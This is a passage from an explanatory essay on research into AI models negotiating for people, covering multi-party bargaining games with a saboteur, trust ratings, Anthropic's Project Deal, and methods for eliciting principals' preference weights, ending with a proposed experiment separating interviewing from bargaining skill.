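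When the parties vote, a model can reach an agreement that it should have refused. Without reasoning first, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, the highest rate of the six model versions in the study. But in about two-thirds of those agreements, a party had accepted a package below its own threshold. Excluding those agreements, its rate was 32 per cent, the lowest of the six. When it reasoned first, it agreed slightly less often, but only 15 per cent of its agreements included a party that had accepted a package below its threshold.

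The main experiment tested whether models could learn whom to trust. The same parties met in 20 games and rated each other's trustworthiness after each game. By the fifth game, they usually gave the saboteur the lowest rating. But seeing their own ratings didn't significantly increase agreement unless the models also had advice on how to use them. With advice, Grok 4.1 Fast raised its agreement rate from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent in one set of games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally better at spotting the saboteur but benefited less.

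In most of the failed negotiations, an honest party proposed a package that all four honest parties could accept, but one of the four voted against it in the hope of getting more. That vote and the saboteur's were enough to block the deal. The party that held out usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that its own vote would be decisive.

Many games ended without a deal that all the honest parties could have accepted, even though every party had an exact score sheet and threshold. This was partly because the researchers had instructed some parties to hold out for more than their thresholds.

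### Models that ask people what they want

Most recent studies still assign preferences to the models. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), for example, gives the buyer and seller of a car lists of preferences, some marked "critical" and others "important". Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, train models to negotiate over repeated rounds of conversations. Such training could make a model much better at bargaining without making it any better at finding out what its principal wants.

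Some researchers have models work out the other side's preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) estimates parties' preferences, but not their thresholds, from their offers and clues in what they say. Such estimates are useful to a negotiator, but an opponent may be trying to mislead the model, whereas a principal normally wants the model to understand.

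Anthropic's *Project Deal* is the closest thing to a real test of a model interviewing the people it represents. For a week in December 2025, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, its model Claude asked employees what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then bargained for them. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 people took part, each with a $100 budget, and that the interviews also covered target prices and negotiating style. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents, which negotiated without asking anyone to approve their offers.

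The preferences and goods were real, but selling a used bicycle is much simpler than settling five issues at once. A target price also differs from the lowest price a seller would accept. An agent will miss good deals if it treats a hoped-for $50 as the minimum, and may sell too cheaply if it guesses a much lower minimum. The number of deals doesn't show how often either happened.

A score sheet needs weights as well as prices. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) has a model turn a person's description of what they want into weights for an additive formula. The formula picks the best item from a list, and the model then revises the weights over several rounds. But people rarely describe their preferences precisely enough to determine the weights. If someone asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life, the model has to decide how much an extra hour of battery is worth. It could also make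 the common human mistake of giving price a large weight even if all the laptops cost nearly the same.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows how to check such weights. People made a series of choices presented by an algorithm, which used their answers to calculate an additive formula for each person. Each person then made ten more choices, and the formula predicted 75.8 per cent of these correctly on average. This is a strict measure, because people could also answer "too close to call", and the formula was right in those cases only if it gave both alternatives exactly the same value. The study also combined the formula with language models. In one version, the formula is used when it shows a clear preference, and a language model given the person's earlier answers and explanations decides the close cases.

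A mediator may not need a full score sheet. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) points out that she only has to find a package close to efficient, so she doesn't need to learn everything about each party. She can ask a party how much a package is worth to it, or just which of two packages it prefers. This takes fewer questions, but she still needs accurate answers.

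### Testing the two skills separately

A model can be good at using a score sheet and bad at obtaining one. Suppose a model interviews the residents' spokesman before the wind-farm talks. He spends most of the conversation complaining about the turbines, so the model gives them 50 points, the payment 30 and the hours 20. The true weights are 20, 50 and 30. The developer then offers a choice between two packages:

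| Package | Score on the model's sheet | Score on the true sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 12 turbines, high payment, short hours | 50 | 80 |
| Middle option on every issue | 65.5 | 60 |

The model picks the second package, which gains 15.5 points on the model's own sheet but loses the residents 20. A scorable game would never reveal this mistake, because the model would start with the correct sheet.

An experiment could measure both skills by using principals whose priorities the researchers already know, such as volunteers who have studied Ms. Sonata's. One model would interview them and write a score sheet. Another would negotiate with that sheet in half the games and the correct one in the rest, and the researchers would score every agreement on the correct sheet. The difference in scores between the two halves would show how much the principals lost through poor interviewing. The difference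 between their scores in the games with the correct sheet and the best scores they could realistically have got would show how much they lost through poor bargaining.

The volunteers would have an advantage over real principals, because they could look up the answers. The residents' spokesman might not know how much an hour of quiet is worth until he gets the model's question, and the way it is asked could change his answer.
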